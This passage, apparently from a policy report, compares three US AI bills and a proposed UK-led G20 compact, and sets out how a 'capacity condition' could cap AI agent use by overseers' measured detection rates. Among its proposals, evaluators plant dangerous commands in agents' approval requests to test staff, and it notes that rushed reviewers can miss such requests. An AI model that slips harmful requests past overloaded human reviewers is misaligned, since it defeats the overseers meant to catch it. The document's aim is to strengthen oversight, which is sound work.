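As of 4 December 2026, the US Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of them law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three proposals and mentions no provision in any of them that links permission to the capacity of human overseers.

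| Proposal | Main feature | Where a capacity condition could go |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The evaluators' duties, and the test for allowing faster growth |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | The conditions of approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations without binding safety standards | The information that companies report |

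The SAFE AI Act draft is the best fit for a capacity condition. Its evaluators would already be inside the companies and, unlike METR, would have government backing. They could plant dangerous commands among the approval requests that a developer's agents send to its staff. If the staff missed too many, the government could use its power over the pace of development to hold back more capable agents until the results improved. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, which would leave time to collect detection rates before setting a minimum rate.

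Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could ask what human oversight a developer assumes when it claims a model is safe. If the safety argument depends on people approving every payment within ten minutes, the regulator could make its approval of the model depend on the developer passing that requirement on to its customers. A condition in the FRONTIER Act would be weaker because the bill has no binding standards to attach it to. Published detection rates would still help show whether deployers differ enough to justify a capacity condition.

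A short clause might work in any of the three: "No operator may run a covered system above the volume at which its overseers have, within the past six months, met the required detection rate and turnaround." The regulator would define the covered systems and set both requirements, and could change them without a new act of Congress.

These bills cover developers of advanced models, so they would do little about the lender with two reviewers. Banking supervisors, medical regulators and similar bodies are better placed to write limits for deployers because they know the work. States could also act first, since none of the bills would override stronger state laws.

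Britain's plan is at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The announcement sets no measure of overseers' capacity. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

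G20 countries are unlikely to agree on a maximum caseload for loan reviewers. They might agree on common definitions of turnaround and detection rate, and promise to make companies publish both when they claim human oversight of a high-risk system. Without such definitions, a country could count the reviewer who has 29 seconds per case as human control.
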